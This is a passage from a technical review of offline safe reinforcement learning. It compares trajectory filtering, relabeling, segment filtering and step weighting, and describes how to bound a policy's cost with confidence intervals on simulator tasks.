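Errors compound more when the selected data covers few states, so compounding is partly a recall problem. A strict classifier can have excellent precision and still leave the policy with too few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Burnwal and colleagues warn that OSIL's policy may produce unsupported actions in states that the recordings hardly cover. On Point-Circle2, they cut the pool in steps from 673 trajectories to 100, and the policy gradually got worse. The same pool also trains OSIL's cost model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy got worse because it had less data to learn from or because the cost model became a worse classifier.

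Some methods try to get more out of the data that remains. A learner like CDT learns to meet a target cost mostly from trajectories with about that cost. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore removes the unsafe trajectories and changes the recorded costs of the others to match the target, leaving their states and actions unchanged, so that every remaining trajectory serves as an example of how to meet the target. Relabeling cannot recover safe trajectories that a classifier wrongly rejected.

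Rejected data can also be useful if it is labelled as bad during training. Gong and colleagues train a policy to make safe, high-return trajectories more likely and all others less likely. On three tasks, this worked better than training on the good trajectories alone. In the driving simulator, their policies earned about three times the normalised return of policies cloned from the safe trajectories, with about the same safety cost. Part of that gain probably comes from favouring high-return trajectories, which plain cloning does not do.

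### Fragments of safe behaviour

Cutting trajectories into segments makes it possible to keep the long harmless stretches that an unsafe run can contain. Haroon and Fleming found that clones of only the truly safe segments were within budget on just two of fifteen tasks, compared with twelve for clones of whole safe trajectories. The segment clones had a cost of 39 on PointGoal1, slightly worse than clones of the whole pool, and 80 on CarButton1, almost twice the whole-pool cost.

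They blame both this and the failure of step-by-step reweighting on breaking up coordinated behaviour. For example, if a robot races towards a hazard and hits it, the segment just before the collision may have no cost, so it passes the filter and teaches the policy to race towards hazards. A filter on whole trajectories would discard the entire run.

Haroon and Fleming also have a proof for methods that weight steps instead of discarding them. It uses a corridor in which the robot chooses a safe or a risky action at every step, and neither choice affects what comes next. In their simulation, a fifth of the trajectories come from an expert who always acts safely. The rest are safe at each step with probability 0.7, so 76% of all actions are safe. A policy cloned from all the trajectories also acts safely 76% of the time, and completes 20 steps without a risky action in only 0.4% of runs. If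 safe actions get 20 times the weight of risky ones, the policy acts safely 98.4% of the time. It then completes 21% of 100-step runs without a risky action, but almost no 1,000-step runs. A policy cloned only from trajectories without a risky action is always safe.

This proof does not explain why safe segments fail. In the corridor, unlike in the real tasks, no action has delayed consequences, so keeping only the safe steps would also give a perfect policy.

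Weighting steps can sometimes work. On PointGoal1, Haroon and Fleming reduced the cost from 31 to 16 by making the weights more extreme, although return fell by more than a third. The same change never brought the cost within budget on two other tasks. Burnwal and colleagues found only a small difference between weighting steps and weighting trajectories. Together, these results suggest that the disadvantage of fragments depends on the task and the method.

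### Learned cost and true cost in the same algorithm

Replacing the learned cost with the true one while keeping the learner fixed isolates the classifier's contribution. Burnwal and colleagues did this with OSIL. The middle column below repeats their assessment of how well the learned cost matched the true one.

| Task | Match with true cost | Policy with learned cost, compared with true cost |
|---|---|---|
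| Walker2d | good | nearly identical |
| Ant | good | nearly identical |
| Swimmer | partial | nearly identical |
| Point-Circle2 | good | worse |
| Point-Goal1 | partial | low cost, but lower return |
| Point-Button1 | partial | low cost, but lower return |

On the three tasks with a speed limit, a perfect cost model would have brought almost no improvement. On Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1, the learned cost seems to have made the policy too cautious. A test that measures only safety would miss this error.

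Burnwal and colleagues found that better supervision produced a better policy on Point-Circle2. The policy got worse as they replaced more of the known unsafe trajectories, up to half, with ordinary ones from the pool. It also got worse when they reduced the number of known unsafe trajectories from 50 to 5. These experiments are the most direct evidence that a better classifier gives a safer policy, but they cover only one task.

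A similar swap by Haroon and Fleming had the opposite result. In their step-weighting method, exact step costs led to a cost of 235 on HalfCheetah, while the learned score led to a cost of 0. They think the learned score helps because it also flags the states around a violation, whereas the exact cost marks only the violation itself. Yet exact *future* costs also give advance warning, and they led to a cost of 297. The learned score also had a much lower return, 544 compared with more than 2,700 for either exact version.

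### Low cost from a policy that does little

On DroneRun, filtering reduced the cost but also cut the return from 383 to 42. Perfect labels would have prevented only part of that loss, since a policy cloned from the truly safe trajectories had zero cost and a return of 160. The loss was avoidable, though, because CDT, trained on the whole pool, had a return of 402 and a cost of 2.9, within the budget of 10.

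PointButton1 is a less obvious example. It is one of the twelve safe tasks, with a cost of 14 against a budget of 25. But the policy's return was −0.1, compared with 7.5 for a policy cloned from the whole pool, so it hardly did the task. Measures of the classifier or the selection would not show this unless they included return.

### Testing the policy itself

Running the policy and recording its return and cost reveals all these failures. Each result needs an uncertainty interval, computed either over episodes, to describe one trained policy, or over training runs, to describe what the same training procedure would produce if repeated.

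Measuring the share of episodes that go over budget requires only a yes-or-no label for each episode. Haroon and Fleming ran 100 episodes with each of five policies per task and calculated upper limits at 90% confidence. Over all fifteen tasks, at most 22% of episodes went over budget with filtered data, compared with 63% for clones of the whole pool and 24% for clones of the truly safe trajectories.

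An interval for the *average* cost needs more episodes, because a few very expensive ones could have been missed. With $n$ episodes, a sample average $\bar C$, a sample variance $V$ and a highest possible cost $R$, the limit they use has the form

$$\bar C+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\delta=0.1$ for 90% confidence. Here $R$ is 1,000, so with 100 episodes the last term alone is 71, and no policy could pass with a budget of 20 or 25. With 2,000 episodes it falls to 3.5. Haroon and Fleming ran 2,000 for each policy, and on ten of the fifteen tasks all five policies had a limit within budget. Some of the results:

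| Task (budget) | Return | Average cost | Upper limit on average cost, worst of five policies | Upper limit on share of episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (20) | 2,124 | 2.3 | 12.2 | 6% |
| PointButton1 (25) | −0.1 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 17% |
| PointGoal2 (25) | 6.2 | 18.5 | 24.0 | 32% |
| PointCircle1 (25) | 33.2 | 21.0 | 65.8 | 29% |
| Swimmer (20) | 116 | 59.7 | 221.3 | 43% |

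PointGoal2 passes on average cost, although almost a third of its episodes may be over budget. PointCircle1 looks safe on average only because the table combines five policies. Three of them had costs between 5 and 7, and the other two had costs of 28 and 59. A developer who trained once could have got any of the five. It would have been hard to predict which one from the selections, since across all tasks their size and unsafe fraction each explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost between training runs.

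The share of episodes over budget also doesn't measure how bad the worst episodes are. If a policy has a cost of 150 in one episode out of ten and zero in the rest, its average cost over the worst fifth of episodes is 75. Burnwal and colleagues report this kind of worst-episode average alongside average cost and return, with 95% intervals over five training runs.

These tests require running a policy that may be dangerous, so they usually need a simulator or a closed site. Checking the selection requires no simulator or closed site and can be done before any training. A test of one policy is also weak evidence about the next, because retraining with the same method can turn a safe policy into an unsafe one, as PointCircle1 shows.
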